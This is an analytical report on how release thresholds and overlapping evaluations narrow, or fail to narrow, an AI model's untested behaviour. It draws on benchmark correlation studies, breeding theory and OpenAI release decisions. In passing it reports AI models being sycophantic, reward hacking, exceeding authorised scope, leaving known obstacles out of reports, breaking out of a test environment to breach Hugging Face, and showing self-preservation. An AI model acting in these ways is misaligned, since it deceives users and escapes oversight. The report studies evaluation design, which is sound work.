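A developer who already has the twenty overlapping tests would gain more from one test unrelated to them than from another twenty like them. If that test also has a correlation of 0.4 with the trait, it raises the explained share from 26% to 42%, a larger gain than the last nineteen overlapping tests provided together. A new test helps only to the extent that the part of its score the earlier tests do not predict is related to the untested trait.

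### Thresholds and exact scores

The formula assumes that the developer compares candidates with identical scores. A threshold gives less information, because the survivors' scores can still differ. The variance of the trait among survivors splits into two parts:

Var(T | pass) = average of Var(T | scores) among survivors + variance of the predicted trait among survivors.

The first part is the variance that would remain if the survivors' scores were all identical. In the normal model it equals 1 − R² whatever the scores are. The second part comes from differences among the survivors' scores and cannot be negative, so no threshold, however high, can reduce the variance below 1 − R². With the twenty overlapping tests, at least 74% of the trait's variance remains.

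For a single test with r = 0.4, an exact score leaves 84% of the variance. Thresholds of different strictness leave more.

| Share of candidates that pass | Rise in the trait's average (standard deviations) | Variance that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.08 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 87% |

Strict thresholds select for better models much more than for similar ones. A test that nine-tenths of the pool passes, like each of the thirty in the earlier example, does little to select for either.

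Nothing like the jump from 18% to 50% can happen in the normal model, because cutting off the lower end of a normal distribution always reduces its variance. The jump can happen only in a lopsided pool, where a small group behaves differently from the rest. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether an untested trait is distributed this way.

### How far capability tests overlap

The value of ρ is high among real capability tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between fifteen benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore repeats much of what a mathematics test has already shown.

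Researchers often summarise such overlap with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component usually captures most of the variation. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which analysed twelve capability tests, it captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used a related method called factor analysis, one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models.

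Some analyses find more than one dimension. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, who fitted three factors (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning) to the scores of 29 models. But comprehension still correlated with the other two factors, at 0.43 and 0.51, and with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70.

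Another way to express the overlap is as an effective number of dimensions, called the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λₖ are the variances of the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₖ²).

It equals k when all components matter equally and 1 when a single component captures everything. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a value of 1.7 for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Six tests with standardised scores would give the same value if every pair had a correlation of 0.71. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) found values between 2.86 and 4.80 for several groups of leading models, including on a set of twelve benchmarks.

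The overlap between capability benchmarks also makes them informative about capabilities nobody has tested. Suppose an untested ability is related to the existing benchmarks just as they are related to each other, so that r and ρ are both 0.73. One test then explains 53% of the variance in that ability and five explain 68%, but nine more raise this only to 71%.

Whether untested abilities fit that pattern depends on why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) gives two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but an ability that no developer had worked on would follow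 the others only in the deep one.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component captured about half the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, favoured agentic tasks (those in which a model acts through a computer over many steps) over vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI treats this as mild evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. The evidence is also weak because many models lacked scores on many benchmarks. The analysis filled these gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than it is.

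A bigger difficulty for a developer is that correlations depend on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models released years apart show inflated correlations, because a new model beats a much older one on almost any task. But a developer's candidates, such as checkpoints from one training run, may have nearly equal general capability, the component that dominates industry-wide data. Their scores would then differ mainly because of noise and the smaller differences between tests. For such a pool, both 0.73 and any value of r taken from public leaderboards are therefore probably too high.

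### Safety and alignment tests

Ren and colleagues found that some tests then used to measure alignment correlated with capability tests about as strongly as capability tests correlated with each other. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675 among chat models. MT-Bench, one of the alignment tests, uses a language model to grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions. Its correlation with the general capability score was 0.787, so a developer who added it to a set of capability tests in 2024 would have learned little new.

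A test's label is a poor guide to whether it repeats what another test has shown. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and grouped them by the concept each was meant to measure. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept. Safety benchmarks were much less consistent. Two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, often had correlations near or below zero, so passing one gave little reason to expect a pass on the other. The researchers point out that low correlations do not make the tests bad, because a concept such as bias may cover several separate behaviours. The patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

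Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, followed rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. A typical BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. A developer that uses it may therefore believe it has added a bias requirement when it has mostly repeated a reasoning requirement.

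How a test is scored also matters. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Free-response tests graded by a language model formed a separate group. A developer who wants a new test to add information might therefore gain more by changing the scoring format than the concept.

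Desai and colleagues found that models with better scores on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model turns down harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off among 134 models. Three factors together captured 77% of the variance across its eight benchmarks, compared with 47% for a single factor. Three refusal tests were at one end of one factor and an over-refusal test was at the other. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, belonged to a different factor that was almost unrelated to refusal.

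Opposed tests can be especially useful together. A model can pass a refusal test by refusing everything and an over-refusal test by refusing nothing, but to pass both it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Under the variance formula, two tests that each have a correlation of 0.4 with an untested trait explain more of its variance as the correlation between the tests, ρ, falls, from 20% when ρ is 0.6 to 32% when it is zero and 64% when it is −0.5.

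The closest measurement to a single developer's pool comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations covering deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and other faults. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but far lower than the figures for capability tests. Some pairs of evaluations with the same purpose agreed closely, including two tests of sycophancy, but two tests of reward hacking did not. The first component explained 28% of the variance, compared with the 15% to 21% expected from shuffled data.

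Low overlap between evaluations means each one measures something new, but this helps predict an untested behaviour only if the evaluations also correlate with that behaviour. The five independent tests in the earlier example explained 80% of the variation in a trait only because each had a correlation of 0.4 with it. In OpenAI's data, the evaluations correlated only weakly with each other, and they may correlate just as weakly with an untested behaviour. The researchers tested this by leaving out one evaluation at a time and predicting its scores from the first component of the other 32. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.288. The variance formula, with r and ρ both set to 0.107 and k to 32, gives almost the same value, 0.29. Squaring this correlation shows that the 32 evaluations explained only about 8% of the variation in the one left out. Under the same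 assumptions, an unlimited number of evaluations would explain about 11%.

General capability accounted for part of that small link. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed the variation associated with scores on science, mathematics and coding tests, the average correlation fell from 0.288 to 0.165. They interpret the remaining correlation as evidence that broad tendencies underlie many alignment behaviours. The remaining correlation supports that view, but it is too weak to give a developer much confidence about an untested behaviour. The estimates are also rough because they come from only 13 models.

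In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under social pressure and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and the researchers describe a general alignment factor similar to the general factor in human intelligence tests. Self-preservation was the exception, as models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the rest.

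Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the contrast. Petrova and Burden's models passed between 43% and 90% of scenarios, so broad differences between developers could push many scores up or down together, while OpenAI's models all came from one company. Petrova and Burden also used one family of scenarios and one language model as judge, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a shared format raises correlations by itself. OpenAI's 33 evaluations came from many sources.

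*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also suggests that correlations weaken within a company. It examined about 40 models from twelve organisations. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for a measure of misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Capability thresholds would therefore have done little to narrow either kind of safety behaviour among those models. Safety scores on AgentHarm, which tests the closely related behaviour of carrying out harmful tasks, predicted jailbreak resistance better, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. Some of that correlation arises because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

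### Twenty-four propensities

Correlations across released models show which behaviours occur together, but not whether changing one changes another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues tested this directly in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026). They chose 24 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and care for the user. They strengthened one propensity at a time and measured how all the others changed, an effect they call spillover.

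For each propensity, the team wrote at least 100 test questions, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. To keep the tests separate, the researchers checked reference answers for each propensity against the scoring rules for all the others and replaced questions that measured several at once. They then used four methods to strengthen a propensity:

- a system prompt, meaning a standing instruction placed before the conversation;
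- eight examples placed in the prompt;
- fine-tuning on 50 examples;
- reinforcement learning, with the propensity's own score as the reward.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Not every method suited every model, which left 240 combinations of propensity, method and model. The researchers excluded 24 that failed to strengthen the intended propensity. In the successful runs, other propensities typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one.

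Spillover was fairly consistent across models when the method stayed the same. Spillover in one model correlated with spillover in the others at 0.83 for system prompts, 0.71 for fine-tuning, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. A correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Some of the agreement may also have little to do with particular propensities, because fine-tuning moved models in characteristic directions whatever its target. The average effect of a model's other fine-tuning runs correlated at 0.58 with the spillover of a new run.

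Agreement was weaker between methods. Spillover from fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.58 with spillover from system prompts, and only 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning. If one model in a developer's pool scored well on cooperation through fine-tuning and another did so through reinforcement learning, their matching scores would be a poor guide to whether they also match on power-seeking or honesty. The correlation between two tests therefore depends on how the developer produced the candidates, and a value measured on one pool may not hold for another.

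Hunter and colleagues also looked for groups of propensities that move together. They limited this analysis to the 19 with the clearest counterparts in human psychology and found three clusters, which together accounted for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy, with weaker links to claims of sentience and acquiring resources;
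- agreeableness and care for users and animals, as opposed to punitiveness, spite and neuroticism;
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

The three clusters were nearly the same in all three models, and they give a developer a rough way to judge whether a new test would repeat an old one. For example, after a test for narcissism, a test for power-seeking adds less information than a test for spite. But half of the variance lies outside the clusters and would remain unexplained even if a developer measured every cluster perfectly. Self-preservation belonged to none of the clusters and was also separate in Petrova and Burden's data, so a developer concerned about it needs to test for it directly.

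Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once, so they cannot separate stable spillover from chance variation between training runs. Training examples for one propensity also inevitably show others, so some of the measured spillover may come from the examples themselves. The clusters describe how propensities move when someone deliberately changes one of them, and candidates that differ only in their random seeds might vary in other patterns.

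### When a requirement increases disagreement

The rule that the largest disagreement can never rise does not apply when the models are changed, as Hunter and colleagues' were. The clearest example comes from research on fairness. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied methods that adjust a classifier so that its errors fall more evenly on different groups of people. They found that requiring fairness as well as accuracy could make equally accurate models disagree more, even though it resembles adding a second test, which might be expected to leave a smaller, more uniform set of models.

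In one small theoretical example, a classifier answers yes whenever a single number exceeds a cut-off, and a cut-off of zero makes the fewest errors. At that cut-off, the classifier's unfairness, measured as the average gap between two groups in their rates of correct and mistaken yes answers, is 0.15. If the developer requires a gap of at most 0.1, zero is no longer allowed, and two other cut-offs tie for the fewest errors. The requirement therefore replaces one best classifier with two, which give different answers for people whose numbers fall between the two cut-offs.

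This is consistent with set inclusion, whose guarantee applies only to fixed thresholds. Both cut-offs were available from the start, but each made slightly more errors than a cut-off of zero. The developer asked for the best classifier among those still allowed, so when the fairness requirement removed zero, the error standard loosened enough to admit the other two, and disagreement rose. Under a fixed error limit loose enough to admit all three, the fairness requirement would only have removed one.

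The experiments involve a different mechanism. Long and colleagues trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and then applied fairness methods to each. On data from a Brazilian college entrance exam, the methods cut the fairness gap from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, the altered classifiers agreed with one another more than the originals had for half of the people, and much less for the other half. In a separate task, predicting how well American high-school students would do, the original classifiers had mostly agreed. After the adjustment, the predictions for about 20% of students varied with the seed almost as randomly as a coin flip.

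Filtering could not have done this, because the ten original classifiers all had similar fairness gaps and a threshold of 0.04 would have rejected every one. The fairness methods replaced them with ten new classifiers, and the originals don't limit how much their replacements can disagree. Two replacements can reach the same fairness score by changing decisions about different people.

How strict the requirement was seemed to matter less than whether the classifiers were adjusted at all. On the high-school data, classifiers adjusted to a strict fairness level varied about as much as those adjusted to a loose one, and both groups differed clearly from the originals. The method also mattered, since one technique produced classifiers that agreed on 90% of the people in the Brazilian data. These were small classifiers for tabular data, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in language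 models.

Long and colleagues also show that requiring each model to be equally accurate for every group, as a fairness condition, does not improve the worst case. For thirteen models that each err on 5% of inputs, the limit is still the 65% given earlier.

Averaging the models' scores was more effective than adding the requirement. On the Brazilian data, combinations of 30 adjusted classifiers varied no more than the original classifiers had across seeds, and they kept their low fairness gaps. On the high-school data, 17 classifiers per combination were enough.

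## Hard thresholds, soft thresholds and the order of applying them

The calculations so far rejected any model that missed even one fixed threshold. Developers can also let strong scores make up for weak ones, or apply their criteria in order of importance. These rules can select different models from the same candidates with the same scores. They also differ in how much they narrow the range of behaviour on untested inputs.

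### Four rules applied to four models

Suppose a developer scores four models from 0 to 100 on two criteria, X and Y. X could be how often a model finishes its tasks, and Y could be how often it stays within its instructions.

| Model | X | Y | X + Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | 70 | 165 |
| B | 94 | 80 | 174 |
| C | 92 | 90 | 182 |
| D | 89 | 95 | 184 |

Each model scores lower on X than the one above it and higher on Y, so no model is better than another on both.

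The developer could set a hard threshold, or absolute floor, on each criterion. With floors of 90 on X and 75 on Y, A fails on Y and D fails on X, so only B and C pass.

A weighted sum makes both criteria soft. The developer chooses weights w and releases the model with the highest total,

w_X · s_X(m) + w_Y · s_Y(m).

With equal weights, D has the highest total, at 184. The developer can also apply the floors first and then rank by total only the models that meet them. It then releases C, because D is below the floor on X.

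Under strict priority with a slack, the developer puts the criteria in order. It keeps every model within a chosen margin of the best score on the top criterion, then does the same on the next criterion with the models that remain. If Cᵢ₋₁ is the set of models that reach criterion i and εᵢ is the slack, the set that goes on is

Cᵢ = {m ∈ Cᵢ₋₁ : sᵢ(m) ≥ bᵢ − εᵢ},

where bᵢ is the best score on criterion i within Cᵢ₋₁. With X first and a slack of 2, the cutoff on X is 93, which leaves A and B. B then wins on Y by 80 to 70. With Y first and the same slack, the cutoff on Y is 93 and only D remains.

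The size of the slack matters as much as the order. If X comes first, A wins with no slack, B wins with a slack of at least 1 but less than 3, and C wins with a slack of at least 3 but less than 6. With a slack of 6 or more, all four models go through to Y and D wins, even though it is the worst on X. Weights have a similar effect when the scores are added together. D wins if a point of X is worth less than 1⅔ points of Y, C wins if it is worth between 1⅔ and 5, B wins between 5 and 10, and A wins above 10.

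Setting minimum scores can lead a developer to choose a model that no weighting of the scores would rank first. For example, a model with 90 on X and 92 on Y would score higher than C on Y and higher than D on X, but at every weighting either C or D would have a higher total. A developer who requires at least 90 on X and then takes the highest score on Y would still choose this model.

### When the order matters

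With absolute floors, the order of the tests doesn't change which models survive, because a model must reach every floor. The developer can therefore stop testing a candidate at its first failure. In the earlier example of 300 checkpoints and thirty evaluations, this cuts the number of evaluation runs from 9,000 to about 2,870 and leaves the same thirteen checkpoints. The order then affects only how much work the testing takes, so it makes sense to begin with tests that take little work or that many candidates fail.

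All this assumes that every surviving model has been run on all 30 evaluations. If the budget runs out after 25, the surviving set depends on which five the developer left until last.

Order starts to matter when a cutoff depends on the best remaining candidate, as it does under strict priority with a slack. Whether a model passes then depends on which other models are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds a fifth model that scores 97 on X and 60 on Y. With X first and a slack of 2, the cutoff on X rises from 93 to 95 and eliminates B. A then beats the new model on Y, so adding the new model has changed the winner from B to A. Under absolute floors, adding a model cannot affect whether B passes.

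Relative cutoffs also mean that adding a test can let in a model that would otherwise have been rejected, so the surviving set is no longer guaranteed only to shrink. If the developer uses Y alone with a slack of 5, C and D survive. If it first applies X with a slack of 2, only A and B reach the test on Y, and B survives. The same thing happened in Long and colleagues' fairness example, where ruling out the most accurate classifier lowered the standard for the rest. A criterion added at the end of the sequence cannot do this, because it only chooses among models that the earlier criteria left.

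A developer that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each stage faces a similar problem. If it keeps the best two on X and then the better of those two on Y, it releases B. If it applies Y first, it releases C. This rule also passes the same number of models however bad the candidates are.

Order also matters when a later result can offset an earlier failure. Suppose the floors are again 90 on X and 75 on Y, but a score of 95 on the later criterion offsets a miss of up to five points on the earlier one. If X is applied first, D misses its floor by one point but its 95 on Y offsets the miss, so B, C and D survive. If Y is applied first, A's 95 on X offsets its 70 on Y, so A, B and C survive. D fails in this order because no later test can offset its score on X. A developer may follow such a rule without ever writing it down, if people overlook an earlier warning because later results are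 good.

### What each rule leaves open on an untested trait

Let T be a trait that no evaluation measures. Assume a large pool in which the scores X and Y are independent, X, Y and T are all normally distributed, and T has a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 with each score it is related to. Each rule keeps a tenth of the pool. When the developer uses two floors, each passes about 32% of candidates. The table gives the share of T's original variance that remains among the survivors.

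| Rule | T rises with X and Y | T rises with X, falls with Y | T rises with X only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floors on X and Y | 77% | 77% | 88% |
| Cutoff on the sum | 73% | 100% | 93% |
| Cutoff on X alone | 87% | 87% | 87% |

A cutoff on the sum works best when T moves with both scores, as a habit of checking one's own work might. When T depends on the balance between the scores, the cutoff leaves T as varied as it was in the whole pool, because two models can reach the same high total with opposite strengths. A readiness to exceed instructions in order to finish a job could be such a trait, rising with X and falling with Y. Floors narrow T in both cases by removing models that are very weak on either score.

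A developer who does not know how T relates to the tests therefore takes less risk with floors. Floors leave four percentage points more variance in the first column but avoid the 100% in the second. No rule can leave less variance than exact scores would, and exact scores would leave 68% in the first two columns and 84% in the last.

Strict priority without a slack amounts to a cutoff on X alone, and most of its danger comes from the choice of order. If T in the four-model example is X minus Y, it ranges from 25 for A to −6 for D. Depending on which criterion they put first, two developers with the same models and a slack of 2 would release B or D, whose T values are 20 points apart in that 31-point range. The floors instead leave B and C, which are 12 points apart.

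Noise can also change which model wins. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, C's measured total exceeds D's about 16% of the time. Their scores on T differ by eight points, so rerunning the same evaluations could lead to the release of a noticeably different model.

### The same choice in animal breeding

Animal breeders faced this problem long before AI developers did. A breeder who wants cows that give more milk and stay healthy has to decide how to use both traits to choose which animals to breed. *The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection* (Hazel and Lush, 1943) compares the theoretical results of three ways to do this.

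Breeders who use independent culling levels set a minimum for each trait, while those who use a selection index score each animal by a weighted sum of its traits. In tandem selection, they work on one trait at a time over several generations. Hazel and Lush compared the three methods by genetic improvement, with the traits weighted by their economic value. They found the index most efficient and tandem selection least efficient for independent traits of equal importance.

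*A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) extended the comparison to unequal and correlated traits. For n equal and independent traits, the index gains √n times as much as tandem selection, or 41% more for two traits and 73% more for three. With two traits, it gains 18% more than culling levels if the breeder keeps half of the animals and 10% more if the breeder keeps a tenth. The normal model above also gives 10%, since selecting on the sum raises the average of a trait related to both scores by 0.99 standard deviations, while using floors raises it by 0.90.

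The index does better because floors discard animals that are slightly too weak in one trait and excellent in another, such as D, which missed the floor on X by one point. According to Young's calculations, the index's advantage is greatest when the traits are negatively correlated. If two equally important traits have a correlation of −0.5 and the breeder keeps half the animals, the index is 43% more efficient than floors, compared with 5% if the correlation is +0.5.

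The difference almost disappears when one trait matters much more than the other. Young measures a trait's importance by multiplying its economic weight, its heritability and its spread in the population. If one trait is four times as important as the other and the breeder keeps a tenth of the animals, the index's advantage is only 3%. At a ratio of two to one, the best culling levels are the top 14% on the main trait and the top 71% on the other. At four to one, the breeder should cull on the main trait alone.

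Floors also have to become more lenient as their number grows. A developer who wants to keep a tenth of the candidates can reject 68% at each of two independent floors, but only about 7% at each of thirty.

In the breeders' result, the index produces the largest expected total, which is the right goal for an AI developer only if the developer is willing to trade every criterion against every other. A breeder keeps many parents, so an animal that is weak in one trait may do little harm to the herd. But a developer may release one model to everyone, and if that model helps users harm themselves, its skill at coding does not make up for that. Floors can also be cheaper. Young notes that the method with the greatest genetic gain is not always the cheapest. An index requires all the scores for every candidate, while floors allow testing to stop at a candidate's first failure.

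Breeders also have a formula for traits they did not select for. Verrier (2004), in *Introduction to Animal Breeding*, gives the expected change in such a trait as

ΔG₂ = r · (σ₂/σ₁) · ΔG₁,

where ΔG₁ is the genetic progress on the selected trait, σ₁ and σ₂ are the genetic standard deviations of the two traits, and r is the genetic correlation between them. Verrier's example is a correlation of −0.4 between the number of eggs a hen lays and their average weight, so breeding for more eggs tends to produce lighter ones. The formula predicts how the average of an unselected trait will move, but not how alike the selected animals will be. It also requires a measured value of r, which an AI developer usually lacks for behaviour it has not tested.

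### A tiered gate in working software

NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates* describes a tool that applies such rules automatically. It compares a candidate with a baseline, for example a compressed model with the full-precision original, and determines whether the candidate can go forward. A written policy assigns each benchmark to a tier. The main sample policy works as follows.

| Tier | Benchmarks | Largest drop allowed | Result of a larger drop |
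| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (science), AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 1 percentage point | Blocks the release |
| Supporting | HumanEval (programming) | 1.5 percentage points | Blocks the release |
| Advisory | TriviaQA (trivia) | No binding limit | Appears in the report only |

A miss in the supporting tier also blocks the release. The two upper tiers differ only in how large a drop they allow. A big gain in programming cannot make up for a loss of 1.1 points in science, because the tool never adds scores together. An advisory result does not affect the verdict, although people who read the report may still consider it.

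Missing evidence never counts as a pass in the upper tiers. If the policy requires a benchmark and the tool finds no result for it, the verdict is NO-GO, just as it is for an excessive drop. If a result exists but lacks question-by-question records, or covers fewer than ten questions answered by both models, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE, unless another benchmark has already caused a NO-GO. Without these rules, a team could pass by skipping the test it expected to fail.

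The sample policy adds a stricter limit for AIME because a fixed allowance permits a larger relative loss when scores are low. Losing one point is minor for a model at 80% but removes a tenth of the score of a model at 10%. When the baseline is below 20%, the policy also limits the drop to 2% of the baseline score, which is 0.2 points at a baseline of 10%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so if each model attempts each problem once, a single extra mistake lowers the score by 3.3 points and blocks the release.

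These limits are relative, but they refer to a fixed baseline instead of the best remaining candidate, so the order of the benchmarks has no effect. The choice of baseline still matters, because if each release becomes the baseline for the next, ten successive releases could each lose 0.9 points on GPQA, pass every check, and end up nine points below the original baseline.

An absolute floor prevents that drift, and MLflow, a widely used tool for managing machine-learning models, lets developers combine a floor with a required improvement over a baseline model. An example in its code sets three conditions, all of which a model must meet: an accuracy of at least 0.8, a gain of at least 0.05 over the baseline, and a relative gain of at least 5%. A model also fails if a required metric is missing. If the baseline's accuracy were above 0.95, no model could pass, because a gain of 0.05 would put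 its accuracy above 100%.

Neither tool requires a candidate to behave like its baseline, so a model can pass with the same score as its baseline but different mistakes. NVIDIA provides a separate command that lists the questions on which the two models differ, but recommends it mainly for investigating failures. A team that follows this advice would not look for these differences in a model that passed.

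### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is an unusually well-documented case of a developer weighing conflicting evidence before a release. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Before each release, it ran several kinds of checks, only some of which could stop a launch.

The safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. The company had evaluations for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. A broad set of automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Internal experts also talked with each new model, in what the company called "vibe checks". A small number of users then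 tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

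The GPT-4o update did well in automated tests and with trial users, and only some expert testers had doubts. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the release process. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts alone, but launched it, mainly because trial users had responded well.

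The testers' doubts were a soft criterion, and good results elsewhere outweighed them. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that researchers are strongly inclined to trust measurements over a gut feeling. Counting or adding up results gives such doubts even less weight when many of the measurements overlap. If ten tests all reflect how much people enjoy the answers and one reflects an expert's unease, equal weighting gives the expert's view one-eleventh of the total.

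The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably score well in both training and the test.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

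OpenAI then promised to let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a release, even when the A/B results looked good and the evidence for the concern was only a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

This commitment could turn a soft criterion into a hard one, but a tester's unease has no natural cutoff. Few models would pass if any complaint could block a release, and if managers decide case by case which complaints are serious enough, the rule still depends on their judgement. The commitment mainly changes the order of the decision, so that managers can no longer use favourable user data to excuse a behavioural problem that the reviewers consider serious.

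GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it. Rolling back to an earlier version had removed the April change, but restoring an old standard doesn't show that it was high enough.

### OpenAI's thresholds in 2026

Behavioural failures led OpenAI to announce on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model missed the company's bar for staying within its authorised scope and for reporting its work accurately to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1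 Astra had improved on laziness. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) adds that it had become worse in the two areas where it fell short.

This is close to the reverse of the GPT-4o decision. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but that did not offset its failures of scope and honesty, as it might have under a weighted sum.

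OpenAI also applies thresholds earlier than it used to. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model has to pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use. The company introduced these and other controls after its models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users.

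Each of these reviews is a hard threshold, but deciding whether a model passes requires soft judgements. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when the model has no live internet access, strong isolation can make up for doubts about its alignment. Once the model reaches users, safety depends more on its alignment. A model that behaves the same way throughout might therefore pass one review and fail the next.

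The company's rules for dangerous capabilities have the same structure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of capability. This requirement is absolute, but people decide what counts as sufficient. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

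Some declines in safety results still do not stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though its reasoning, which the company's monitors check for signs of misbehaviour, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reported this decline alongside improvements in alignment and resistance to jailbreaks, and extended its monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. In this report's terms, monitorability was a soft criterion in that decision.

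The November release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol is harder to classify. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A similar fault was one of those that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released, yet OpenAI released these models. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment evaluations. OpenAI also found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. The two decisions could both follow from a fixed minimum for honest reporting that GPT-6.1 Astra missed and GPT-6.2 Astra cleared, or from a softer rule under which the size of the decline and the available remedies both count.

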